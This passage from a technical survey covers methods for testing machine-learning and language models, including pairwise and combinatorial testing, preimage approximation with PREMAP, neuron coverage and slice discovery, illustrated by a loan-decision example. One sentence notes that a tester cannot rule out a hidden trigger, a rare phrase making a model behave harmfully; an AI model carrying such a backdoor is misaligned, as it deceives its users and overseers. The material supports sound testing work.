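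A combination can also shift a model's output further than any of its parts does alone, even without an interaction, because the separate effects add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference person, further than either identity alone would put her. Many audits would report this as an effect of the combination. On artificial data with no interactions, flagging every pair that exceeded both of its separate effects wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 identity pairs. Comparing each pair with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 pairs, though it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets when the answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale. In an audit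 of 13 open models, this stricter comparison flagged 3.0% of the pairs.

Effects that only add up can still combine to cause a wrong decision. Suppose the loan model computes a score and rejects applicants below a limit, and each of five unfavourable values lowers the score slightly. The model might then reject an applicant only when all five occur together. This is a five-way failure even though the five values do not interact in the score, and a pairwise array would probably miss it. If the model also returns a probability of approval, the tester can see it fall with each unfavourable value and predict the rejection.

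### How many factors a software failure involves

Pairwise testing had been popular for years before anyone counted how many conditions real failures require. Researchers at NIST began to do so in 1999, using failure reports. Kuhn and colleagues compared several kinds of software:

- **Medical devices.** Of 109 recalls with enough detail, 97% involved a fault that testing every pair would have revealed. The most complex required four conditions.
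- **An early web browser and web server.** One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six.
- **The planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe.** Pairwise tests detected over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error, but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces.

They also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and again found no failure that required more than six conditions. Some famous failures required only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than its predecessor's, which caused a number conversion to fail. NIST's *Our Research Program* now cites thousands of failure reports, with no failure involving more than six interacting variables.

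NIST calls this the interaction rule. From this rule, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* argues that if every failure involves t or fewer factors, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations would therefore be "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if each variable has a small set of discrete values, or of classes whose members the software treats alike, and failures do not depend on long sequences of events. They add that nobody can know in advance how many factors a new system's failures will involve.

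The reports also include only failures that someone noticed and explained. Failures that need eight conditions would rarely occur and would be hard to diagnose, so finding none in this many reports is weaker evidence against them than it seems. In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions.

### Whether the rule holds for learned models

One likely reason for the rule is how people write programs. A program fails when it takes the wrong branch, and programmers seldom write a branch that depends on many conditions. Kuhn started with the number of conditions in program branches, simulated how testing removes the easier faults, and got a result close to the pattern in the failure reports. This explanation does not apply to neural networks because, as Kuhn points out, a network runs the same code for every input, and its behaviour depends on connections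 and weights set in training. He lists as an open research question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors.

Some evidence suggests that language models respond mainly to small groups of words. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) hid different sets of words or sentences in an input, recorded how the output changed, and fitted a formula that adds up the effects of single items and groups. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" matter as a pair. Most influential groups had fewer than five members. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that influential groups usually contain smaller influential ones. When they dropped one member from a group, the rest also ranked among the strongest effects more than 80% of the time. Tests of small combinations would therefore often give clues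 to larger influential ones.

These findings don't yet justify stopping at five factors. Kang and colleagues set their method to recover groups of up to about five members, so it was poorly suited to finding larger ones. Both studies also examine words within one input, whereas a tester wants to know which conditions matter across many inputs. Their formulas are chosen to fit the output on average, and a formula can do that well while missing a rare exception. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does report effects that involve many input variables, though these were the least stable when the wording of the prompt template changed slightly.

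The rule also assumes that the tester has identified the relevant factors and divided each into suitable values. The choice of factors mattered in an experiment by Cody and colleagues, who trained a classifier on upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of value pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%. But this relationship depended on one of their four factors, the image's position in a compressed representation learned by a second network. Without that factor, coverage did not correlate with error, because the other factors, such as the density of the image, hardly change with rotation.

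With the right factors, coverage identified inputs that the classifier was more likely to get wrong. At a rotation of 45 degrees, it correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training, and 18% of the images with at least one pair that had not.

Finally, the rule works only if one test per combination is enough, which is doubtful for language models because their answers can vary between runs and between letters with the same five values. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier work used combinatorial testing on deep learning to get diverse inputs and coverage, and did not model how combinations affect behaviour.

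### M3-Test: checking a small test set against a complete one

The most direct way to find out what a small set of tests misses is to also run every combination. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four open models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and altered the image, the wording or both. The image edits were blur, noise, compression, and brightness or contrast changes. The text edits were typos, neighbouring-key errors, character confusions such as "3" for "e", spacing or punctuation changes, and random capitals. Each edit had four strengths.

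Every question therefore had 20 versions with only the image edited, 20 with only the text edited and 400 (20 × 20) with both edited. With the original, this makes 441 inputs per question. The four models gave 2.6 million responses in total. Two people checked 300 of the edited questions and judged that all had kept their meaning.

Wan and Wang then considered only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-edit versions. An engineer who tested one change at a time would have accepted these questions as safe.

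| Model | Questions that passed every single-edit test | Share of their joint records that failed | Share of questions with a joint failure | Share still failing elsewhere after the 25 strongest combinations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% | 11.4% |

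The second and third columns of figures show the same failures counted in two ways. A record is one answer to one version of a question. For Qwen2.5-VL, 540 questions with 400 joint versions each make 216,000 records, of which 1,111 failed, or about one in 200. These failures came from 155 questions, about seven each, so more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure. If all 1,111 failures had come from three questions, the share of failed records would have been the same, but fewer than 1% of the questions would have been affected.

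The share of failed records estimates how often a randomly chosen combination of edits causes a wrong answer. The share of affected questions measures how many questions the model gets wrong under at least one tested combination, so it rises as the tester tries more combinations. With only three kinds of image edit and three kinds of text edit, the average share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL was 16.4% instead of 28.7%. A report should therefore give the share of affected questions with the number and kinds of combinations tested.

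A common shortcut is to test only the strongest edits, which here means 25 combinations of a full-strength image edit and a full-strength text edit. These tests missed many failures, as the last column shows. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question had a few confused characters. With both edits it answered "Brown", although it had passed all 25 of the strongest combinations. One reason the strongest combinations miss failures is that the text edits are random, so the strongest version may change different letters from a weaker one. Combining the strongest image edit with the second-strongest text edit exposed failures on more than half of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that the 25 tests had missed.

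Wan and Wang also compared different orders for running 25 joint queries on each question, skipping versions identical to one already tested. The table shows the share of affected questions that each order found.

| Order of testing | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 arrays | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
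| Strongest edits first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treated the kind and strength of each edit as four factors and covered every pair of their values in 25 tests. They did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse on every model than starting with the strongest edits. Pairing every strength with every kind of edit requires many tests of weak edits. The failures also occurred at particular combinations of all four factors, which a pairwise array may not include.

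The learned order ranks the 400 combinations by how often they made the other models fail on other images. Its lead over strongest-first was clear for three models but within the margin of error for BLIP-2. Building the order from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000 queries to the other models, so it makes most sense for a developer who has kept the results from earlier versions.

Chance and grading errors explain only a small part of these results. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing cases failed. They also reviewed 71 failures that were each the only failure for a question, where a grading error would matter most, and upheld 57. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may differ for larger ones. The study is still a good reason not to treat pairwise coverage as a substitute for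 measuring failures.

### Choosing t

Kuhn and colleagues suggest choosing t from the failure history of similar systems. If no known failure in those systems has involved more than four factors, they would test all 5-way combinations. Few developers have such a history for a language-model application, so the choice depends mostly on the budget and how harmful a missed failure would be. The lender has only 288 combinations, so it can test them all.

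A tester can use a different t for different factors. If the lender is most worried about debt, employment and religion, 24 applications can cover all 24 triples of values for those factors, as well as every pair among the five. That is eight more tests than the pairwise array uses, and half the minimum needed to cover every triple among the five. The same approach would suit prompts like those Jadhav and colleagues tested. A developer might cover format, role and urgency fully and everything else in pairs.

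### Handling impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur, and the tester should remove them before building the array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four settings of a computer system. One rule about which settings go together reduces the 36 full combinations to 34, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

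Deleting invalid tests from a finished array doesn't work, because each test also covers valid pairs. Suppose the lender's form does not allow temporary employment in the high income band. One of the 16 applications in the array breaks this rule, and it is the only one that combines high income with medium debt. Changing its employment type to "permanent" keeps that pair but loses two others, temporary employment with medium debt and temporary employment with a formal letter. To restore them, the tester can give the applicant with upper middle income and medium debt a temporary job and a formal letter. The 16 tests then cover all 100 valid pairs.

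Such repairs become difficult when there are many rules. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Rules can also imply further rules. If A requires B and B requires C, then A without C is impossible too, even if that isn't listed as a rule. Tools for generating arrays can take such rules as input, and the arrays they produce are usually good enough even when they are not the smallest possible.

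Testers of a language model should be careful about which combinations they rule out as impossible. A form may reject a negative income, but an applicant can write a letter that is both polite and threatening. Combinations that are merely unusual should stay in the test set.

### Spending a fixed budget

With 1,440 queries, a tester can try 90 letters for each of the 16 applications in the pairwise array, or five letters for each of the 288 full combinations. Either way, the tester gets 90 letters for every income–debt pair. The full set also includes every triple, so it is the better choice if a new combination is no harder to prepare than a new letter, as is usual when a language model writes the letters. Arrays are useful when there are too few queries for the full set or when each combination is hard to prepare.

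When there are too many combinations to test them all, it can help to let early results guide later tests. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of chatbots and how well in-car assistants find places such as restaurants. Requests to the assistants had 13 features, which could be combined in more than 11 million ways. The paper's tool keeps the requests that produced the worst answers, then mixes and changes their features to create new ones. In runs of two to three hours, it found about 2.5 times as many failures on average as the other methods, while 4-way combinatorial testing found about as many as random testing. Failures were common in these systems, and even GPT-5-Chat failed about a quarter of the tool's tests, so random tests found some easily.

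A method can record more failures by finding the same few patterns repeatedly. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped DeepSeek-V3's safety failures by similarity, their tool had found failures in 79% of the groups, compared with 88% for 4-way testing and 89% for random testing. On GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to break, their tool found failures in the most groups. A tester who wants a list of patterns could therefore start with an array or random combinations and then search adaptively around the failures.

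Part of the budget should go to finding out which combination caused each failure. Kuhn describes a simple first step, which is to list the combinations in the failed tests and cross out those that also occur in passed tests. Suppose the model decides wrongly on only one of the 16 loan applications, from a self-employed applicant with a lower middle income and high debt. Four of that application's ten pairs of values also occur in applications that passed, which leaves six possible causes, such as high debt with self-employment. Since a language model might fail on a different letter with the same values, the tester should try several letters before crossing out a pair. If none of the six pairs causes the failure by itself in further tests, the next candidates are triples.

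## Computing input conditions from the model's own structure

If a model is simple enough to analyse, a tester with white-box access can work out which inputs lead to each output without running any tests. The resulting list of conditions can be complete, because it comes from the computation that produces every output.

### Reading the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each result leads to another test or to an output. Each path from the first test to an output defines an input condition. Every input follows exactly one path, so these conditions cover all inputs without overlapping.

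Suppose the lender replaced its language model with a tree that follows its policy exactly. The tree could have these six paths:

| Debt payments | Income | Self-employed for under two years | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 40% | any | either | reject |
| 21–40% | low | either | reject |
| 0–20% | low | yes | reject |
| 0–20% | low | no | approve |
| 0–40% | not low | yes | reject |
| 0–40% | not low | no | approve |

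Religion and writing style appear on no path, so they can't affect the tree's decision. Counterfactual edits couldn't establish that for the language model, however many were tested. The list of paths also stays short, because a tree with 1,000 questions has only 1,001 paths.

The guarantee covers only the features that the tree receives. If a language model first read the letter and filled in the employment type, the applicant's writing style could affect that entry, and the paths would not show it. The list also grows quickly when a model combines many trees by a vote, because the output then depends on one path from each tree. With 100 trees of six paths each, there are up to 6^100 (about 10^78) combinations, although many contain conflicting conditions.

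### Working out a preimage by hand

A neural network has no such paths to read, but it does have an equivalent of the full list. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, restrict it to a bounded region of inputs and write it as

{x in C : f(x) is in O},

where f is the network, C is the input region and O is the set of outputs. If O is "approve", the preimage contains every application in the region that the model approves.

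A very small network shows what a preimage looks like. Let x₁ be an applicant's time in the current job and x₂ the applicant's income, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible inputs form a unit square. The network has two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

It approves the applicant when h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.25. Units of this kind, called ReLUs, return a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each is therefore either on or off, and within any on-off pattern the whole network is a linear function. Two units have four patterns:

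| h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | The network approves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | never |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁, which is negative | never |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25 |
| on | on | 2x₂ − 1 | x₂ ≥ 0.625 |

The preimage of "approve" therefore has two pieces. One contains the applicants with x₂ at least as large as x₁ and x₁ + x₂ at least 1.25. The other contains those with x₁ greater than x₂ and x₂ at least 0.625. Their areas are 0.141 and 0.070, so the network approves about 21% of the square, though not necessarily 21% of real applicants.

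Together, the two pieces give the exact income an applicant needs. Up to a job time of 0.625, the required income is 1.25 − x₁, so more time in the job makes up for a lower income. Beyond that, the required income stays at 0.625. A tester who tried a few dozen applicants might notice that both factors matter without finding the point where job time stops making a difference.

Checking every on-off pattern is difficult because the number of patterns can double with each unit. A network with 50 units can have up to 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15, and checking a million per second would take about 36 years. A network can only reach this maximum if it has enough inputs. With two inputs and one layer of 50 units, the units' boundaries are lines that divide the square of possible inputs into at most 1,276 areas, each with one pattern. But testers most need help with models that have many inputs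 and several layers.

### Bounding the network with linear functions

Zhang and colleagues' tool, also called PREMAP, avoids listing every pattern by approximating the preimage. It first computes the lowest and highest values, l and u, that each unit's weighted sum z can take in the input region. If both are positive or both are negative, the unit is always on or always off there. If l is negative and u is positive, the tool encloses the unit between two straight lines:

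αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Combining these bounds layer by layer gives one linear function that is never above the network's output and another that is never below it.

In the small network, both weighted sums range from −1 to 1. With α = 1, the bounds are

0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.5 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁.

The network must approve wherever the lower bound is at least 0.25, which is where x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 3.5. This region covers 4% of the square, or about a fifth of the preimage. The network must reject wherever the upper bound is below 0.25. The remaining two-thirds of the square contain every applicant the network approves, along with many it rejects.

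Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of result an under-approximation and the second an over-approximation:

- **Under-approximation:** every input in it produces the output, but other inputs may produce it too.
- **Over-approximation:** every input that produces the output is in it, but so may be inputs that do not.

An under-approximation can prove that at least a certain share of a region receives the right output, while an over-approximation can prove that no input outside the approximation produces a dangerous output.

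PREMAP tightens the bounds by splitting the input region and repeating the calculation on each part. It can halve the range of one input, or separate the inputs that turn a unit on from those that turn it off. In the small network, splitting on h₂ makes the lower bound give exactly the two pieces of the preimage, so the under-approximation covers all of the preimage instead of a fifth of it. The over-approximation becomes exact only after a further split on h₁.

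The order of the splits matters in larger networks, since halving the range of each of d inputs creates 2^d parts. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate where the approximation differs most from the preimage, and splits there first. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid approximation. The bounds guarantee that every input in the approximation belongs to the preimage, but PREMAP estimates the share of the preimage it covers from samples.

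### What PREMAP and its successor can handle

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on networks that choose a parking space, advise pilots on avoiding a collision, and control three simulated vehicles. For the first two tasks, they aimed for under-approximations that covered 90% of the preimage and over-approximations no larger than 110% of its size. For the three vehicles, the targets were 75% and 125% on the largest input region tested.

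| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Under-approximation: share of preimage covered | Over-approximation: size relative to preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 94.5% in 1.1 s | 108.1% in 1.1 s |
| Collision advice | 4 | 21 | 90.8% in 10.8 s | 104.1% in 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 75.5% in 30.6 s | 124.6% in 11.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 75.1% in 76.2 s | 124.9% in 72.3 s |
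| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 75.0% in 589.9 s | 124.4% in 41.5 s |

An earlier method that computes the exact preimage took 53 minutes on average for the parking network and 1 hour 46 minutes for the collision networks. It could not handle the other three. In one collision scenario, where "clear of conflict" was the correct advice, PREMAP showed in 5.6 seconds that the network gives that advice for at least 90.8% of the input region.

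The results are harder to read than the paths of a decision tree. The under-approximation for formation flying has 677 pieces, each defined by limits on weighted sums of eight inputs. A computer can check whether an input falls in a piece, but few pieces would translate into a pattern as simple as "low income and high debt".

For images, the approximations cover only small changes to a single picture. Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and six layers of 100 units. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly classified versions of the picture in about six minutes. When a 4 × 4 patch in the centre could take any values, it covered 43% in about eight and a half minutes.

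*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2. It gives priority to splitting on units where the linear bounds are loosest, and uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers as well. The tests used traffic signs with a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels that could take any colours. For a network with three layers of 300 units, PREMAP2 reached 90% of the preimage within ten minutes in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for the original. The figures were 70% and 36% for a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) whose first layer alone has 28,800 units.

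PREMAP2's improvement over the original tool on the vehicle tasks depends on how the original splits the input region. When both versions split on units, PREMAP2 covered 46.5% of the preimage for formation flying in ten minutes, and the original covered none. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original split on inputs and reached 75% on the same region in about three minutes, so networks with few inputs may not benefit from the newer method.

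PREMAP2 can also weight inputs by how common they are, which is useful for a lender. Björklund and colleagues applied it to a small network that predicts whether someone has a high income and was trained on data that did not include the person's sex. When inputs were weighted to resemble a real population, the network predicted a high income for 51–53% of women and 67–69% of men, according to the average bounds. The gap is about 14 to 17 percentage points. Björklund and colleagues conclude that it exceeds their limit of 0.15. If that limit refers to the difference between the two shares, the lower end of the range is within it.

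### Why this does not work for prompts

These guarantees do not carry over to prompts for large language models, for three reasons.

Halving an income range gives two meaningful groups of applicants, but text is discrete, and the tokens in a model's vocabulary have no comparable order. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a tester could draw a region around those numbers. Almost no point in that region would correspond to actual text, so the share of its volume with a given output would be a poor estimate of the share of prompts with that output. A proof for the whole region would still apply to the prompts inside it, but if the region were wide enough to include very different words, the bounds would usually be too loose to prove anything.

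Scale is another obstacle. The networks in the table have at most 512 hidden units, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. Most large language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so fixing which units are on no longer makes the model linear. The model also generates text one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input, so bounds on a long answer would have to hold through hundreds of steps. Björklund and colleagues list transformers as future work.

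Finally, the methods need a formal description of the outputs. PREMAP requires a set of linear inequalities, such as "the score for 'approve' is at least as high as the score for 'reject'". Such inequalities would suit a loan model that answers with one word, but nobody has them for "the letter is curt" or "the answer helps a burglar". A judge model could decide whether an answer fits such a description, but the tester would then have to compute bounds for the judge as well.

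Tools that read a language model's activations can give clues about what it responds to, but they do not produce a complete list of the input conditions that change its output. Without that list, a tester cannot rule out a hidden trigger, such as a rare phrase that makes the model behave harmfully.

### Counting the units that tests activate

A less demanding use of a model's structure is to measure how much of it the tests have exercised. Since a neural network runs the same code for every input, counting lines of code is of little use, and *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage instead:

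neuron coverage = units activated above a threshold by at least one test / all units.

Coverage varies greatly between networks. The 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks, while the test data for a malware detector reached 100%.

Tests can achieve full neuron coverage and still show little of what a network does. In the small network from before, an applicant with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5 turns on both units, so with a threshold of 0 this one test achieves 100% neuron coverage. The network rejects the applicant, so the tester has not yet seen an approval.

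Later measures are more detailed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject. Some measures divide each unit's range into sections and count the sections reached. Others count combinations of active units, much as a covering array covers combinations of input values. Surprise coverage measures how far the activations differ from those seen in training.

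*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that one leading measure, NLC, can fall when tests are added, which a coverage measure should not do. NLC is based on how much the units' activations vary. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's designers proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to work out how much remains to be covered.

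### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

The studies that Guo and colleagues review generally found weak links between coverage and a model's robustness or fairness. One concluded that high-coverage tests had exposed many errors mainly because their creators had altered the inputs to cause errors. It found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. Surprise coverage did better than counts of active units in some comparisons. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared two forms of surprise coverage, among other measures, with known faults and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

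Coverage-guided searches may still find faults that other searches miss, although earlier work found coverage-guided searches less effective than those that use gradients to find harmful changes to an input. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that retraining models with a gradient-based method did not repair the faults that coverage-guided searches had uncovered. This is a reason to consider using both kinds of search, but it doesn't mean that high coverage is evidence of few remaining faults.

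Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models, from BERT to a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They altered test inputs and separated the alterations that caused errors from those that did not. If coverage detected faults, the alterations that caused errors should have raised it much more than the others. The difference was only 0.32%, which suggests that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide test creation increased the number of error-causing inputs only slightly (the paper gives both 4.56% and 3.35%).

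The measures were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure, coverage reflected how widely the test inputs were spread, and in 30 it reflected how evenly they represented the different categories. A developer could therefore treat low coverage as a sign that a test set is too narrow. Ren and colleagues recommend weighing such benefits against the computation needed to measure coverage, which is considerable for large models. They left out measures that count combinations of units within a layer or along a path, because the computation those require grows exponentially.

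*LeCov* (2024) argues that the older measures are also inadequate for language models because they ignore the step-by-step generation of text. It proposes counting a unit as covered if it is active at any step of an answer or, more strictly, at more than a set number of steps. This fits the way language models work, but the tester still doesn't know what to test next. If an array lacks the pair "high income and medium debt", the tester knows which application to write. Knowing that no test has activated a unit doesn't show which prompt would, and there may be no realistic prompt that does.

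## Finding patterns in recorded inputs and outputs

A lender that has used its loan model for a year has a log of real applications and the model's decision on each. An auditor can search this log for patterns that no one would predict from the lending policy, such as a phrase that often goes with rejection. The auditor can count outcomes for properties that a program can check, or group similar applications and look for groups in which the model does unusually badly.

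### Counting outcomes for readable rules

Suppose the log contains 400 applications, 100 of them from freelancers:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total | Odds of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Other | 60 | 240 | 300 | 60/240 = 0.25 |

The model rejected 40% of the freelancers and 20% of the others. The odds ratio divides the odds of rejection in one group by the odds in the other:

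(40/60) / (60/240) = 2.67.

A value of 1 would mean no association. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of roughly 0.0001, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if employment type were unrelated to the decision.

The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is still unknown. Suppose 30 of the freelancers had traded for less than two years and the model rejected all of them, as the lender's third rule requires. It would then have rejected 10 of the other 70 (14%), a lower rate than for applicants who do not freelance (odds ratio 0.67). In that case, the log would contain a strong association between freelancing and rejection only because the model had followed the policy.

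Software can do this kind of counting for many rules at once. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) presented Slice Finder, a tool that searches for slices, which are subsets of the data that match a rule. Each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "country is Germany and gender is male". It tries rules with few conditions first. It reports a slice if the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is significantly higher there than in the rest of the data and the difference is large enough to matter. For a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, the loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

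The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) note in *Divisi* that methods which search all combinations work poorly with hundreds or thousands of features. Many tools therefore skip combinations that occur too rarely. One example in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) uses a minimum of 0.5% of the records. A minimum saves computation and avoids conclusions based on a handful of cases, but the tool won't report any rarer pattern, however large its effect.

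### Why large searches produce false finds

The original loan table has only five factors but 1,199 simple patterns. If none of these patterns were related to the decision, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still flag about 60. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,199 patterns, a pattern's p-value has to be below 0.05/1,199, or about 0.00004. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it also discards many real associations. The freelance pattern, with a p-value of 0.0001, would not pass.

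False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported patterns that are false, so an auditor who accepts 5% can expect about one false pattern in every 20 reported. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05/1,199. It keeps every pattern up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. If the freelance pattern had the tenth-smallest p-value, its limit would be 0.0004 and it would pass. Slice Finder uses a related method that works when the tests come one after another and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

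Held-out replication is a more direct check. The auditor searches one part of the log for patterns, then tests the patterns found on the other part. Of 60 patterns that passed by chance the first time, only about three would pass again. However, each part contains fewer examples than the full log, so the search is more likely to miss weak or rare patterns.

These remedies address only associations that arise by chance. If the freelance association comes from the two-year rule, it will replicate in every log the lender collects.

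### UNMASK: from proposed patterns to patterns a model uses

Text such as a letter has no ready-made fields to count, unlike a loan form. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to invent the fields. It studied natural language inference, where each pair of sentences has the label "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, are small and old, but earlier research had established which shortcuts they take, so the results could be checked against those known shortcuts.

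The method, which is a hybrid, has five stages:

1. A language model reads batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each one it writes a description and a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One such pattern is "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. The pipeline removes duplicates. A second language model checks whether the code matches its description, and the first rewrites it if necessary. The pipeline then merges similar patterns that are true of mostly the same pairs.
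3. It runs the code on 5,000 labelled pairs. Fisher's test, with false-discovery control, selects patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, and the pipeline repeats the test on the other part. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns that replicate.
4. It looks at pairs in which a pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does without the pattern.
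5. A language model rewrites pairs to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly, by more than three percentage points on average.

| Stage | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the language model | 625 |
| After removing duplicates | 395 |
| With code that matches the description | 301 |
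| After merging patterns true of the same pairs | 172 |
| Ten best that replicated | 10 |
| Used by BERT | 9 |
| Used by RoBERTa | 6 |

The results were the same for three separately trained copies of each classifier. Both classifiers used the number of words the two sentences share, which is associated with "follows", and negation in the second sentence, which is associated with "contradicts". Three other patterns associated with "contradicts" affected BERT but not RoBERTa. The data are the same for both, so counting labels could not have revealed this difference.

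The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, has a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second. Neither classifier met the criteria for using it. This is only weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

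The researchers also ran the method on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Words such as "excellent" and "worst" were strongly associated with the labels, with average odds ratios of about 5. SST-2 had enough examples to test five patterns by editing, and IMDB had enough to test eight. BERT used none of the 13. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. The edits have to preserve the meaning, so a review that loses "excellent" should still be positive, and a sound classifier that responds to praise should still call it positive. The researchers tested only one trained copy of BERT on each collection.

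A third test used online comments labeled for toxicity. The ten single words most strongly associated with the label were all insults. UNMASK, which has a language model propose the patterns, revealed a problem that this word ranking missed. Its ten patterns included terms for race, religion and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women.

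### Grouping inputs by similarity

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which rules out most patterns of topic or style. Slice discovery groups similar inputs, so it does not need a test for each pattern. A neural network first converts every input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. An algorithm then clusters the embeddings, taking into account where the model made errors. A person or another model then describes what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

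The approach assumes that errors form groups, which they often do. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) examined code that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote in a compiler language. Three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the faulty outputs, and one of them, which looks for three nonexistent operators, caught 35%. The full set of 20 filters still missed about a quarter of the errors.

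Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed an influential version of slice discovery for images and medical recordings. For images, it uses a network that has learned from pictures and their captions, so a picture and a phrase that describes it have similar embeddings. The clustering step assumes that the data come from a fixed number of groups, and scores how well an input fits group j by

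P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ,

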